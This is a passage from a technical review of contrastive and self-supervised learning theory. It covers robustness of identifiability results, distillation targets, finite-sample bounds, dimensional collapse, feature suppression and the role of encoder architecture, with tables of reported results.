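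The 2026 paper also shows when a small KL divergence is enough. The squared logit distance is always at least twice the KL divergence. In the other direction, if both models give every label a probability of at least t, with t below 1/3, then

d² ≤ (4(log t)²/t) × KL.

A floor on the probabilities rules out output vectors of unlimited length, so the earlier construction no longer works. But the bound multiplies the KL divergence by a large factor, about 191,000 for t = 0.001, so even a KL divergence of 0.0001 only guarantees a squared logit distance of at most 19. That is more than the squared distance of 18 between the two rearranged models with ρ = 3. With k labels, t can't exceed 1/k. For 50,000 tokens, even the largest possible t would require a KL divergence of about 0.00000004 to guarantee a squared distance of 1, and real language models give many tokens far less probability than that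 t. A better proof would not help much, because Nielsen and colleagues show that the factor 1/t is unavoidable, up to logarithmic terms.

SimCLR has a floor of this kind because its similarities lie between −1 and 1. With 4,096 candidates and a temperature of 0.5, every candidate gets a probability of at least 4 in a million. At a temperature of 0.1, the floor drops below one in a trillion. Lowering the temperature therefore has the same effect as lengthening the output vectors.

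### Teachers and students

The choice of distance matters in distillation, where engineers train a student model to reproduce the predictions of a teacher. Nielsen and colleagues trained some students to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher and others to minimise the squared or the absolute difference in logits. They used three datasets: synthetic points with seven labels, the photographs of CIFAR-100, and SUB, a collection of generated bird images. Each image in SUB has one of 33 species as its label and one of 33 attributes, such as a crest colour. The teachers for SUB learned both. The students saw only the teacher's predictions of species, and the researchers then tested whether a linear classifier could find the attribute in the student's representation. The averages over 25 students were:

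| Dataset | Student's loss | Label accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL | 0.999 | 0.58 | – |
| Synthetic | Squared logit difference | 0.999 | 1.00 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 0.48 | 0.52 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit difference | 0.49 | 0.76 | – |
| SUB | KL | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| SUB | Squared logit difference | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
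| SUB | Absolute logit difference | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

On SUB, the KL students predicted the species slightly better than their teachers, whose accuracy was 0.91. But a linear classifier recovered the attribute from the students with an accuracy of only 0.06, compared with 0.92 from the teachers, where random guessing would score 0.03.

The experiments are a less clear test of the theory. On the synthetic data and SUB, the students trained on logits also reached a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it. The KL students could therefore have come closer to the teacher's distribution, and part of their dissimilarity may reflect poor optimisation. The results show that logits are a better training target here, but not how a student with a very small KL divergence would behave.

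Matching logits also has a drawback. Nielsen and colleagues point out that a teacher's scores for very unlikely labels may be mostly noise, which the student would then copy.

### Alignment losses when every factor varies

For alignment losses, the clearest positive result is Theorem 3 of *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* It keeps the assumption that the factors are Gaussian and that each has correlation ρ between the two views, but it no longer requires an exact minimum. Let the encoder's outputs have mean zero, let their covariance matrix differ from the identity by at most ε, and let the alignment loss exceed its lowest possible value, given the outputs' total variance, by at most δ. Then some orthogonal matrix Q satisfies

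E ‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², with D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)).

D bounds how many units of variance can be curved when the alignment loss is within δ of its minimum. The linear part of an output has correlation ρ between the views, and any curved part has correlation at most ρ². Moving one unit of variance from the linear part to a curved part therefore raises the loss by at least 2(ρ − ρ²) = 2ρ(1 − ρ). The remaining term bounds how far the linear part can be from a rotation.

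With ρ = 0.9, each unit of curved variance adds at least 0.18 to the loss. An excess loss of 0.018 then gives D = 0.1 and a squared error of at most 0.11, if the covariance is exactly right. The encoder that returns z₁ and (z₁² − 1)/√2 instead of the two true factors reaches the bound exactly. Its excess loss is 0.18, so D = 1 and the bound is 2, which is also its squared error for the best choice of Q.

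The bound becomes useless as ρ approaches 1, for the same reason as in the weak-augmentation example. At ρ = 0.99, an excess loss of 0.018 allows 0.91 units of curved variance instead of 0.1. The bound also becomes useless as ρ approaches 0, where the views have almost nothing in common. For a given excess loss, the guarantee is strongest at ρ = 0.5.

A direct calculation gives a similar bound for InfoNCE in the sphere model of Zimmermann and colleagues. There the excess loss, with unlimited negatives, is the average KL divergence between the true distribution of partners, p, and the encoder's model of it, q. Neither density can get close to zero, because all the vectors have length 1 and the concentration κ is fixed. The calculation has four steps, given here for three coordinates and κ = 3.33:

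1. Let ℓ = log q − log p. Since q integrates to 1, the KL divergence is the average over partners of e^ℓ − 1 − ℓ. The limits on the two densities keep ℓ above −8.6, and for such values e^ℓ − 1 − ℓ is at least 0.10ℓ². The average of ℓ² is thus at most about 10δ.
2. The least likely partners have a density 117 times lower than under a uniform distribution. Averaging over random pairs instead of positive pairs therefore raises the limit to about 1,130δ.
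3. Apart from a term that depends only on z, ℓ equals κ(h(z)·h(z′) − z·z′). Dividing by κ² gives a limit of about 102δ on the mean squared error of the inner products, once that term is removed.
4. Multiplying by the coordinates of z and averaging over z turns these nearly correct inner products into a linear formula that predicts z′ from h(z′). This multiplies the limit by the number of coordinates, 3.

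A linear regression from the representation to the factors then has

R² ≥ 1 − 310δ.

An excess loss of 0.0001 guarantees an R² of at least 0.97, and an excess loss of 0.001 guarantees at least 0.69. At 0.01 the bound guarantees nothing, although the true R² may still be high because each step of the calculation is loose. The bound's constant rises steeply with κ, reaching about 17 million at κ = 10, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.1. Zimmermann and colleagues' theorem is therefore robust in principle, but in practice this bound only helps when partners are widely scattered.

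### Content and style

In von Kügelgen and colleagues' model, the content is identical in both views, so the correlation between views is 1 for the content and for every function of it, linear or nonlinear. The factor 2ρ(1 − ρ) is then zero, and the LeJEPA bound does not constrain how the encoder represents the content. The half of the argument that limits style still applies.

Suppose the style variables are Gaussian, independent of the content, and have correlation ρ between the views. Any part of the output that varies with style at a fixed content then has a correlation of at most ρ, so

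output variance caused by style ≤ alignment loss / (2(1 − ρ)).

An output spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.083. With one such output, ρ = 0.9 and an alignment loss of 0.001, style contributes at most 0.005 to that variance, or 6% of it. The bound doesn't require the encoder to be smooth, and it holds for any number of content variables. An encoder with a nearly minimal alignment loss therefore has outputs that depend little on style, unless the augmentation is weak.

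The other half of Theorem 4.4, that the encoder keeps the content, is not robust in this way, even with a single content variable. If the content u is uniform between 0 and 1, only the smoothness assumption excludes the tent-shaped function, which gives u and 1 − u the same output. A short parabola can replace the function's corner between u = 0.499 and u = 0.501, and further smoothing can change the loss by an arbitrarily small amount. The smoothed function still gives u and 1 − u the same output, but its outputs are slightly concentrated near the maximum, which raises the loss from 0 to 0.002.

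This encoder's output doesn't depend on style, and its loss is only 0.002 above the minimum, but it maps u and 1 − u to the same output. Since the two are equally likely given that output, the best prediction of u is always ½, and even an ideal nonlinear regression has an R² of 0. Making the parabola shorter brings the loss arbitrarily close to 0. The InfoNCE loss is also nearly the same for this encoder and the correct one, because both align the views perfectly and their outputs have almost the same distribution.

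Limiting how sharply the encoder can bend would restore a margin by excluding very short parabolas. A small variation in the content would also restore one. If u changed between views by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, the correct encoder would have an alignment loss of about 0.01. The folded encoder is twice as steep, so its alignment loss would be about 0.04. This difference is far larger than the 0.002 by which the fold reduces entropy, so training would favor the unfolded encoder. Such variation violates the theorem's assumption that content never changes. The LeJEPA theorem relies on the same effect, in a setting where every factor varies.

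### Slightly wrong assumptions

The conclusion of an exact theorem can change abruptly when an assumption fails slightly. By Cai and colleagues' theorem, for example, the best encoder drops colour even if only one caption in a thousand gives a random colour. Such rare errors add little to the loss. If colour is a single number spread evenly between 0 and 1, an encoder that keeps it has an average distance of only 0.0003 between image and caption. Encoders that nearly minimise the loss may therefore keep colour, and the theorem predicts their behaviour badly because it describes only exact minimisers.

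The brittleness that Buchholz and Schölkopf found for piecewise linear mixing functions also affects theorems about any other class of functions, such as polynomials, that can approximate every continuous invertible function arbitrarily closely. For every false solution, such a class contains functions close to it that data can hardly distinguish from the true model. Every continuous invertible function is "close to" such a class, so it is not meaningful to ask whether a real mixing function is.

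Local isometries, which preserve small distances, are not dense in this way. To measure how far a mixing function is from a local isometry, Buchholz and Schölkopf compare its matrix of derivatives at each point with the nearest rotation, do the same for the inverse function, and average the deviations over the latent space to get a quantity Θ. Their proof uses a theorem from the mathematics of elastic materials. By this theorem, if a map's derivative is close to some rotation at every point, the whole map is close to a single rotation plus a shift, even though the nearest rotation could differ from point to point.

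Theorem 4.1 applies this to representation learning. Of all the models that reproduce the observed distribution, the one whose inverse is closest to a local isometry recovers the true factors up to a rotation, a shift and an error of at most a constant times the deviation from isometry, Θ. If the true factors are independent and suitably non-Gaussian, applying linear ICA to the recovered ones gives a mean correlation coefficient of at least 1 − CΘ² for small Θ.

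The guarantee covers only the chosen model. Other models may reproduce the data equally well but have factors unrelated to the true ones, because the mixing function is no longer identifiable once it can deviate from isometry. Finding the right model requires solving a non-convex optimisation problem that the paper describes as difficult in practice. The result also requires a connected latent space, which excludes factors that come in separate clusters.

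Little of this applies to the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues on content and style. The theorem allows every smooth invertible mixing function, so it does not depend on a restricted class that false solutions could approximate. Its fragile assumptions are that the two items in each pair have exactly the same content and that the encoder is smooth.

### What finite samples guarantee

Training on a finite sample adds another source of error, because a low loss on the sample doesn't guarantee a low population loss. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Lyu and Fu, 2022) analyses Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner's method, which uses auxiliary variables. In the exact proof, the network's output equals a difference of log-densities when data is unlimited. This gives an equation that holds everywhere, and differentiating it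 separates the sources.

With N samples, the equation holds only approximately, and differentiating it can turn a small error into a large one. For example, 0.001·sin(1000y) never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 1. Lyu and Fu therefore first bound the average gap between the learned output and the ideal one, then estimate derivatives from the function's values at nearby points. The resulting error falls as N grows, and it includes a term for what the network cannot represent. A larger network reduces that term but needs more data, so a network of intermediate size is best.

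Their measure of success is the cross-derivative of each true source with respect to two learned components, which is zero when each source depends on only one component. It is also zero for a sum such as y₁ + y₂, so a small value alone doesn't exclude a linear blend. The exact theorem uses further equations, which involve products of first derivatives, to exclude blends.

*Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision* (2021) is closer to the content-style setting. It studies two views that have both shared and private components, and includes a finite-sample analysis. One experiment weakened the shared components relative to the private ones. At a shared-to-private power ratio of −10 decibels, the estimated mutual information between the first view's representation and the true shared components was 2.41. At −30 decibels, where the private components have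 a thousand times the power of the shared ones, it was 1.16. The corresponding figure for the private components rose only from 0.01 to 0.11. The encoder lost much of the content while taking in little of the private components, which fits the asymmetry between the two halves of the content-style theorem.

For a model with finitely many possible views, *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2025) instead bounds the error in inner products between representations. It proves that the squared error of the whole table of inner products, after centring, is at most a multiple of the excess risk. Inner products determine a set of vectors up to a rotation or reflection, so the bound concerns the geometry of the representations. But it compares the encoder with the ideal one for the observed views, which encodes how often views occur together. Relating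 this ideal encoder to hidden factors requires a model of how the views arose.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, bound how well an encoder ranks candidates. Their measure is the probability that a true partner gets a higher similarity than a random item, with ties counted as half. If the contrastive loss, which they multiply by the temperature τ, exceeds its lowest possible value by δ, then this probability is within

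√(2δ/τ)

of the best achievable. For τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.063. A good ranking doesn't imply the right geometry, since any increasing function of the similarity gives the same ranking.

The inequality is also uninformative for the content-style model. When two views share a continuous variable exactly, an unrestricted similarity function can push the loss towards −∞. Every encoder with a finite loss then has infinite excess loss, so the bound allows any shortfall.

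Li and colleagues also bound the difference between training loss and population loss. With n anchors and m negatives shared among them, the bound shrinks like 1/√n + 1/√m, up to logarithmic terms, whereas several earlier bounds grew with the number of negatives. This matches practical experience, where more negatives help until the number of anchors becomes the limiting factor. The term for negatives contains the factor exp(4B/τ), where B is the largest possible similarity and τ is the temperature. For B = 1, this factor is about 3,000 at τ = 0.5 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ at τ = 0.1. The bound therefore shows how the difference scales with n and m, but it is far too loose to certify a trained model.

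Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning*, bound the loss of a classifier trained on the representation. The bound is the sum of the contrastive loss, an error from the finite sample, and a quantity they call internal discrepancy. Internal discrepancy is the distance between the average representation of an item's possible partners and the average representation of the item's class, averaged over items. It is zero if partners are independent draws from the same class.

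The internal discrepancy can distinguish encoders that the contrastive loss cannot. For example, if the class depends on whether the content u is below or above ½, the encoder that returns u has class averages of 0.25 and 0.75 and an internal discrepancy of 0.125. The tent-shaped encoder has an average of 0.5 for both classes and an internal discrepancy of 0.25. But computing the internal discrepancy requires class labels, which self-supervised training does not have.

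## What does training find in practice?

An encoder with a nearly minimal loss may be close to the one a theorem describes or very different from it. This depends on how far gradient descent gets before it stops and which of the many low-loss encoders it tends to reach.

### Whether training can reach an optimum

Yan, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Finding Local Optima in Contrastive Learning*, studied how hard it is to find a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. Their input is a list of weighted triplets. Each triplet (x, y, z) requires item x to lie closer to y than to z. The Triplet Loss, an older relative of InfoNCE, charges each triplet its weight times

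max{‖f(x) − f(y)‖² − ‖f(x) − f(z)‖² + α, 0}

where f gives the items' positions and α is a margin.

Finding a local optimum of this loss is at least as hard as a broad class of continuous optimisation problems for which most researchers believe no efficient algorithm exists. A similar result holds for maximising the total weight of the satisfied triplets, even if all the items lie on a line. The proof for the line starts from the known hard problem of dividing the vertices of a weighted graph into two groups so that moving any single vertex would not improve the division. Triplets with very large weights hold a few boundary points in place, and each vertex's group then depends on which side of the boundary it lies. For some inputs, every local search method, including gradient descent, needs exponentially many steps.

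These inputs depend on weights of very different sizes. If all m triplets have the same weight, every improving move satisfies at least one more triplet, so a local search can make at most m moves. SimCLR gives every image the same weight. Yan and colleagues also don't prove hardness for InfoNCE, and their items move individually or through a simple linear model, not through a network with millions of parameters. In the simplest synthetic test by Zaliaduonis and colleagues, a generic network reached almost exactly the lowest possible loss. Assuming the usual conjectures, the hardness results rule out a general guarantee for triplet objectives, but they don't predict that training fails on photographs.

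### Directions that training loses or learns late

There is direct evidence that encoders trained on photographs fall short of the ideal optimum. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 passes through the data and computed the covariance matrix of its 128 outputs on the validation images. If the outputs had been spread evenly over the sphere, all 128 singular values would have been equal, but some were nearly zero, so the outputs lay almost entirely in a lower-dimensional subspace. This is called dimensional collapse, and it occurred even though the training loss pushes the representations of negative pairs apart.

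Jing and colleagues found two mechanisms in linear networks. In a network with a single weight matrix W, augmentation by added noise, and InfoNCE, gradient descent changes the weights according to

dW/dt = WX, with X = Σ₀ − Σ₁

where Σ₀ measures how much the data vary between images and Σ₁ how much the augmentation varies them. Along a direction where the augmentation is stronger, X has a negative eigenvalue, and if X stays fixed the corresponding weights shrink exponentially to zero. This kind of collapse is close to what the content-style theorems ask for, since a direction that the augmentation changes so strongly is mostly style.

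The other mechanism also removes directions that the augmentation hardly affects. With two weight matrices in a row, training aligns them, and their paired singular values σ₁ and σ₂ then grow at the rates

dσ₁/dt = a σ₁σ₂² and dσ₂/dt = a σ₂σ₁²

where a is positive and depends on the data. Suppose that a = 1 for two directions, and that both singular values start at 0.2 in one direction and at 0.1 in the other. The network's response to a direction is the product σ₁σ₂, so the first response starts out 4 times as large. At time 12 it has reached 1, while the other is still about 0.013, a ratio of 76. In a network with one layer the ratio would have stayed at 4. The weaker direction does not shrink, but it falls so far behind that the outputs are nearly flat along it.

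Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, describe the order in which an encoder learns its directions. They solved the training of a linear encoder with a simplified Barlow Twins loss. Let γⱼ be the variance of the data along direction j multiplied by its correlation between the two views, and let sⱼ be the strength of the encoder's response to that direction. When the encoder starts out aligned with these directions, the loss and the rate of learning are

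L = Σⱼ (1 − γⱼsⱼ²)² and dsⱼ/dt = 4γⱼsⱼ(1 − γⱼsⱼ²).

If sⱼ starts small, it stays small until about the time

τⱼ = −log(γⱼsⱼ(0)²) / (8γⱼ)

and then rises quickly to its final value.

Suppose an encoder has two outputs and its input has two features, both identical in the two views. Background brightness affects many pixels and has γ = 1, while object shape affects few and has γ = 0.1. With sⱼ(0)² = 0.0001, the encoder learns brightness at time 1.2 and shape at time 14.4. The loss falls from 2 to 1, stays there for more than ten times as long as the first drop took, and then falls to 0. Stopping training on the plateau would produce an encoder that doesn't encode shape, although shape is content and the exact minimum requires encoding it.

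If the encoder has only one output, it can reach a loss of 0 with either feature. More generally, any set of directions with positive γⱼ can give a loss of 0, as long as there are as many directions as outputs. Different minimisers can therefore contain entirely different information, and which one the encoder reaches depends on training. From small initial weights, training finds the directions with the largest γⱼ. This solution also has the smallest total squared weight, because each direction needs sⱼ² = 1/γⱼ. In this model, training favours features that vary strongly in the input, whether or not they are needed later.

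Simon and colleagues saw the same stepwise pattern when they trained ResNets with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg. Each time the loss dropped, the outputs gained one dimension. The steps were clearest when the initial weights were very small, but they were still visible with realistic settings. When a trained encoder shows dimensional collapse, some of the missing dimensions may therefore be ones it would have learned with longer training.

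### Why a few features can nearly minimise the loss

Once an encoder can pick out an input's partner from the candidates, learning more does little to lower the InfoNCE loss. With K candidates, a constant encoder has a loss of log K, so the task requires only log K nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This is 8.32 nats for K = 4,096, and quadrupling K adds only 1.39 nats.

Suppose that an image has several independent features, each with 100 equally common values and identical in both views. An encoder that knows some of these features can rule out every candidate that differs in any of them, and must guess among the rest. If N wrong candidates remain, its loss is log(1 + N). Averaging over random candidates gives:

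| Features learned | Information they carry (nats) | InfoNCE loss | Average probability given to wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.32 | 99.98% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.72 | 98% |
| 2 | 9.2 | 0.26 | 18% |
| 3 | 13.8 | 0.003 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 18.4 | 0.00003 | 0.002% |

Each feature carries the same amount of information, but the fourth lowers the loss by only 0.003. The last column matters for training because the gradient with respect to a wrong candidate's similarity is proportional to that candidate's probability. After three features, the signal for learning a fourth is about 500 times weaker than at the start. Reizinger and colleagues call this loss saturation, where the loss is very close to its optimum but small remaining differences can separate qualitatively different models. They consider it a frequent obstacle to good representations and note that identifiability theory, which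 assumes the optimum has been reached, does not address it.

The table applies when similarities have no upper limit. SimCLR's cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, and a related calculation for this case shows that dimensional collapse can raise the loss very little. At a temperature of 0.5, with many negatives and perfectly aligned views, outputs spread evenly over a sphere in all 128 dimensions have a loss 1.98 below that of a constant encoder. Using only 64 of the dimensions raises the loss by just 0.016. At a temperature of 0.1 the increase is about 0.38, so a lower temperature penalizes unused dimensions more heavily.

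When an encoder learns easy features first and the loss then saturates, it may never learn other features. Researchers call this feature suppression. On Causal3DIdent, the rendered dataset of von Kügelgen and colleagues, encoders trained with large crops recovered the background hue perfectly but the object's class with an accuracy of only 0.28. In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) ran a more controlled test. They added a few pseudorandom pixels to each CIFAR-10 photograph, so that every view carried a mark of the image it came from. The marks barely changed how the photographs looked and were unrelated to the ten classes.

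A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, neither of which relies on ordinary convolutions, used the marks to reach a much lower contrastive loss than a ResNet-18, but they classified images hardly better than chance. The ResNet-18 ignored the marks and classified as well as before, although its loss remained far from the minimum. Saunshi and colleagues measured both loss and accuracy on unseen images, so overfitting doesn't explain the result.

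### Minimisers on a finite training set

On a finite training set, an unrestricted encoder can map each image to its own point in almost any arrangement, so it doesn't even need a shortcut.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025), in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss*, describe all the solutions for the loss behind SigLIP, Google's family of image-text models. Let Uᵢ be the representation of image i and Vᵢ that of its caption, all of length 1. The sigmoid loss judges each combination of an image and a caption separately:

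Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−t Uᵢ·Vᵢ + b)) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ log(1 + exp(t Uᵢ·Vⱼ − b))

Training adjusts the inverse temperature t and the bias b along with the encoders. The loss is never negative. It can approach 0 when, for some threshold r and some margin m > 0,

Uᵢ·Vᵢ ≥ r + m for every i, and Uᵢ·Vⱼ ≤ r − m for all i ≠ j.

If we then set b = rt, every term tends to 0 as t grows. Conversely, any sequence of encoders whose loss tends to 0 must approach an arrangement that satisfies these inequalities, possibly with m = 0.

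Any set of distinct points meets the condition. If image i and its caption share the point Xᵢ, then Uᵢ·Vᵢ = 1, while the largest product between different items is below 1, so a threshold halfway between the two works. The points can be assigned to items in any order, because swapping the points of two items leaves the set of inequalities unchanged. A dog can therefore be placed near a truck and far from every other dog. For InfoNCE with a trainable temperature, Bangachev and colleagues find a similar condition, except that each item may have its own threshold.

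A fixed temperature is more restrictive, but the restriction doesn't help. Earlier work cited by Bangachev and colleagues shows that if the outputs have more dimensions than there are items, the minimisers of InfoNCE place all items equally far apart, so two dogs are as far from each other as a dog is from a truck.

SigLIP models nearly meet the single-threshold condition. On ImageNet validation images, 95% of the matching pairs in one of the two largest models had a similarity above about 0.077, and 95% of the mismatched pairs had one below about 0.049. Matching pairs had an average similarity of only about 0.14, whereas perfectly aligned pairs would have a similarity of 1. A plane could separate the image representations from the text representations without error. In the theorem about images and captions, by contrast, both encoders compute the same function at the minimum. A trainable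 temperature makes exact alignment unnecessary, because a large t turns a small gap in similarity into near certainty.

These results describe which arrangements of the training items minimise the loss, assuming the encoders can produce any arrangement. They don't show that SigLIP's arrangement is arbitrary. The models work well on new images, so something other than the loss on the training items must have led training to a sensible arrangement.

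### Guarantees that ignore the function class

Saunshi and colleagues used this freedom to raise a general objection to earlier guarantees. Several papers had used only properties of the augmentations, the labels and the loss to prove that a low contrastive loss implies good classification. Such a guarantee applies to every encoder with the same loss, so it is vacuous if even one of them classifies badly.

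The construction needs augmentations that are disjoint, meaning that no view could have come from two different images. Given an encoder g, it shuffles the N images with a permutation π. The new encoder gives each view of image i the output that g gives image π(i) under the same crop, colour change and so on. If all images are equally common, the loss stays the same because the shuffle only relabels them. But the outputs are no longer connected to the classes. A linear classifier on d outputs can produce only about Nᵈ of the 2ᴺ possible labellings, so when d log N is much smaller than N, no linear classifier does much better than chance after most shuffles.

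Researchers tested whether real augmentations are disjoint by training a ResNet-18 to identify which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from the same class a view came from. It was right more than 99.5% of the time on new views, even with SimCLR's full set of augmentations. This greatly limits one well-known guarantee, which depends on how often views of different images coincide. If the error in identifying images is ε, the guarantee is informative only when the excess loss is at most of order ε², or roughly 0.00003 for an error of 0.5%. The test used a fixed set of images, and telling 5,000 images apart is easier than telling apart all possible photographs, so the result is better evidence about the training loss than about the population loss.

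This argument does not refute the identifiability theorems, because they assume a smooth encoder and continuously varying factors, and no smooth function of the factors can shuffle photographs arbitrarily. But on a finite training set, smoothness does not rule out any shuffling, because a smooth function can take any prescribed values at finitely many distinct points. The theorems therefore need both smoothness and unlimited data to rule out shuffling.

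Discrete factors bring the problem back even with unlimited data. In an example by Saunshi and colleagues, an input is a long list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label depends on the first few. The augmentation leaves those alone and multiplies all the others by a random number between 0 and 1. This seems well chosen, since it changes only what doesn't matter. The signs of the irrelevant numbers survive, however, so strictly speaking they are content too, and each view still reveals its whole original. The results were:

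| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed minimiser that keeps the relevant numbers | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed minimiser that shuffles the inputs | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network, penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Of the three trained encoders, the linear one has the highest loss and by far the best accuracy. The other two are networks with the same architecture and nearly the same loss, but a change to the training procedure makes their accuracies differ by 15 percentage points.

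An appendix to *The Trade-off between Universality and Label Efficiency of Representations from Contrastive Learning* (2023) points out that assuming hidden factors isn't enough to guarantee that a linear classifier can separate their values. Suppose the content consists of two binary factors, and an encoder places their four combinations at the four compass points of a circle. If the two combinations that share a value of the first factor lie opposite each other, no straight line separates that factor's two values. Placing those combinations side by side would make the values separable without changing the loss. The paper therefore adds an assumption about how labels depend on the hidden factors.

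How much the architecture matters on real data depends on the augmentations. With SimCLR's full set on CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18, the vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer had similar accuracies at similar losses. Without cropping, their accuracies at similar losses differed. Even with the full set, Saunshi and colleagues produced an encoder with a low loss and poor accuracy by slightly changing a ResNet and training it against the labels. Bad near-minimisers therefore exist for standard augmentations, but ordinary training doesn't seem to find them.

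The pattern was similar for short news articles with four possible topics. The researchers made views by dropping 30% of the words, dropping and reordering words, or cutting the article in half. An encoder that adds up a vector for each word reached about 90% accuracy under every scheme. With a transformer, a low loss did not reliably bring good accuracy under any scheme, and the same was true of a recurrent network under some schemes.

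### How a limited encoder can help

*A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) shows how restricting the encoder can improve the guarantee. Its loss combines the alignment loss with a penalty that pushes the covariance matrix of the outputs towards the identity, much as Barlow Twins and VICReg do. The possible views form a graph, with links between any two that can be a positive pair. If different images never share a view, this graph splits into as many clusters as there are images, and an unrestricted encoder can separate any of them. A limited encoder may be unable to separate most of these clusters, and then has to learn the coarser groups that it can represent.

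Their Theorem 3.6 makes this quantitative. Divide the data into clusters that the encoder can represent, and let α be the probability that partners fall into different clusters. Let β be the smallest possible ratio, for any output the encoder can compute, of the squared difference between partners to that between random members of the same cluster. A large β means that the encoder can't split a cluster further. If there are as many outputs as clusters and the label is constant on each cluster, then a linear classifier on the minimiser has a squared error of at most

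(α/β) · P_max/(P_min − α)

where P_max and P_min are the shares of data in the largest and the smallest cluster. With ten equal clusters, α = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the bound is about 0.01.

The example with the lists of 1s and −1s shows how large the benefit can be. HaoChen and Ma use a version in which s of the d numbers keep their values, the label is one of these s numbers, and the augmentation shrinks the others by at most half. A linear encoder with s outputs that minimises the loss always allows perfect prediction of the label. An unrestricted encoder with any number of outputs up to 2^(d−1) can minimise the loss and still be useless for predicting the label. With d = 30 and s = 5, 5 outputs are enough for the linear encoder, while an unrestricted encoder can fail even with more than 500 million.

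Convolution helps in a similar way when the label depends on a small pattern of s numbers that can appear anywhere in an input of d numbers. A convolutional network applies the same detector at every position, so 2ˢ outputs, one for each possible pattern, are enough for it to minimise the loss and reveal the label. A fully connected network can treat the same pattern at different positions as unrelated, and may fail to reveal the label with any number of outputs below d·2^(s−1). For a pattern of 4 numbers in an input of 1,000, 16 outputs are enough for the convolutional network, while the fully connected network may fail with fewer than 8,000.

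HaoChen and Ma also tested whether real architectures are limited in this way. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with m outputs, rescaled the outputs to be uncorrelated and equally variable, and measured the remaining disagreement between partners:

| Number of outputs | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | Wide ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
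| 100 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 300 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

HaoChen and Ma interpret the rise from top to bottom of the table as a sign that the networks can divide the images well into about 10 groups but not into 300. Yet in Saunshi and colleagues' test, a ResNet-18 learned to tell 5,000 images apart almost perfectly, which suggests that a similar network could separate 300 arbitrary groups if it were given the group labels. The disagreement in the table may therefore reflect the solutions that contrastive training finds more than the limits of the architecture. HaoChen and Ma leave the effect of the optimiser to future work, along with InfoNCE and encoders with more outputs than their theory allows.

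### Encoders that match the data

Neither of these studies measured whether the encoder had recovered known factors. Zaliaduonis and colleagues did, in their tests on the sphere with one factor fixed, which violates the support condition and makes the loss favour the wrong answer. Besides the generic network, they trained encoders designed to invert the particular process that generated the data. The averages over five runs were:

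| Generating process | Generic network, loss | Generic network, R² | Purpose-built encoder, loss | Purpose-built encoder, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the factors | 5.71 | 0.06 | 6.06 | 0.99 |
| Linear map to seven dimensions | 5.71 | 0.05 | 6.04 | 0.99 |
| Separate rotations of slices of the sphere | 5.85 | 0.25 | 6.22 | 0.88 |
| Spiral | 5.95 | 0.72 | 6.08 | 1.00 |

The purpose-built encoders succeeded despite their higher loss because they could not represent the distorted solutions with lower loss. They still distorted the factors where they could. The encoder for the linear process is a linear map followed by rescaling to length 1, so it can shrink the varying factors slightly, and its loss of 6.04 is a little below the 6.08 of an encoder that returns the true factors.

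Building such an encoder requires knowing how the data arose. The encoder for the spiral contains the formula for undoing the rotation, including its exact rate, and has to learn only how far to turn each point. The experiment shows that restricting the encoder can make up for information missing from the pairs, but nobody has the corresponding formula for photographs.

Convolutional networks are a much weaker restriction, based on the assumption that nearby pixels belong together and patterns can appear anywhere. In Zaliaduonis and colleagues' comparison of architectures on CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 moderately outperformed the fully connected network with all augmentations, and its lead grew substantially when cropping was removed, in line with Saunshi and colleagues' results. The fully connected network did about as well with cropping alone as with all augmentations combined.

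This evidence is indirect, as Zaliaduonis and colleagues acknowledge, because CIFAR-10 has no known factors and linear probe accuracy doesn't measure whether a model has recovered them. Convolutional networks also beat fully connected ones on photographs when trained with labels, where identifiability isn't at issue. The widening gap is harder to explain by this general advantage, but removing the crops changes the training task as well as the support of the partners.

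### The projector

In most contrastive methods, the loss compares the outputs of a projection head, or projector, but engineers discard the projector after training and use the layer before it. In Rusak and colleagues' ImageNet experiment with InfoNCE, accuracy was more than ten percentage points higher before the projector than after it.

The theorems describe the projector's output, which enters the loss, but engineers use the representation from the layer before the projector. The projector can't add information, so if its output determines the content, the earlier layer must determine it too. But that layer may also contain style that the projector removes, and it may encode the content in a form that a linear classifier can't recover. Block-identifiability at the projector's output therefore gives no reason to expect the earlier layer to be free of style.

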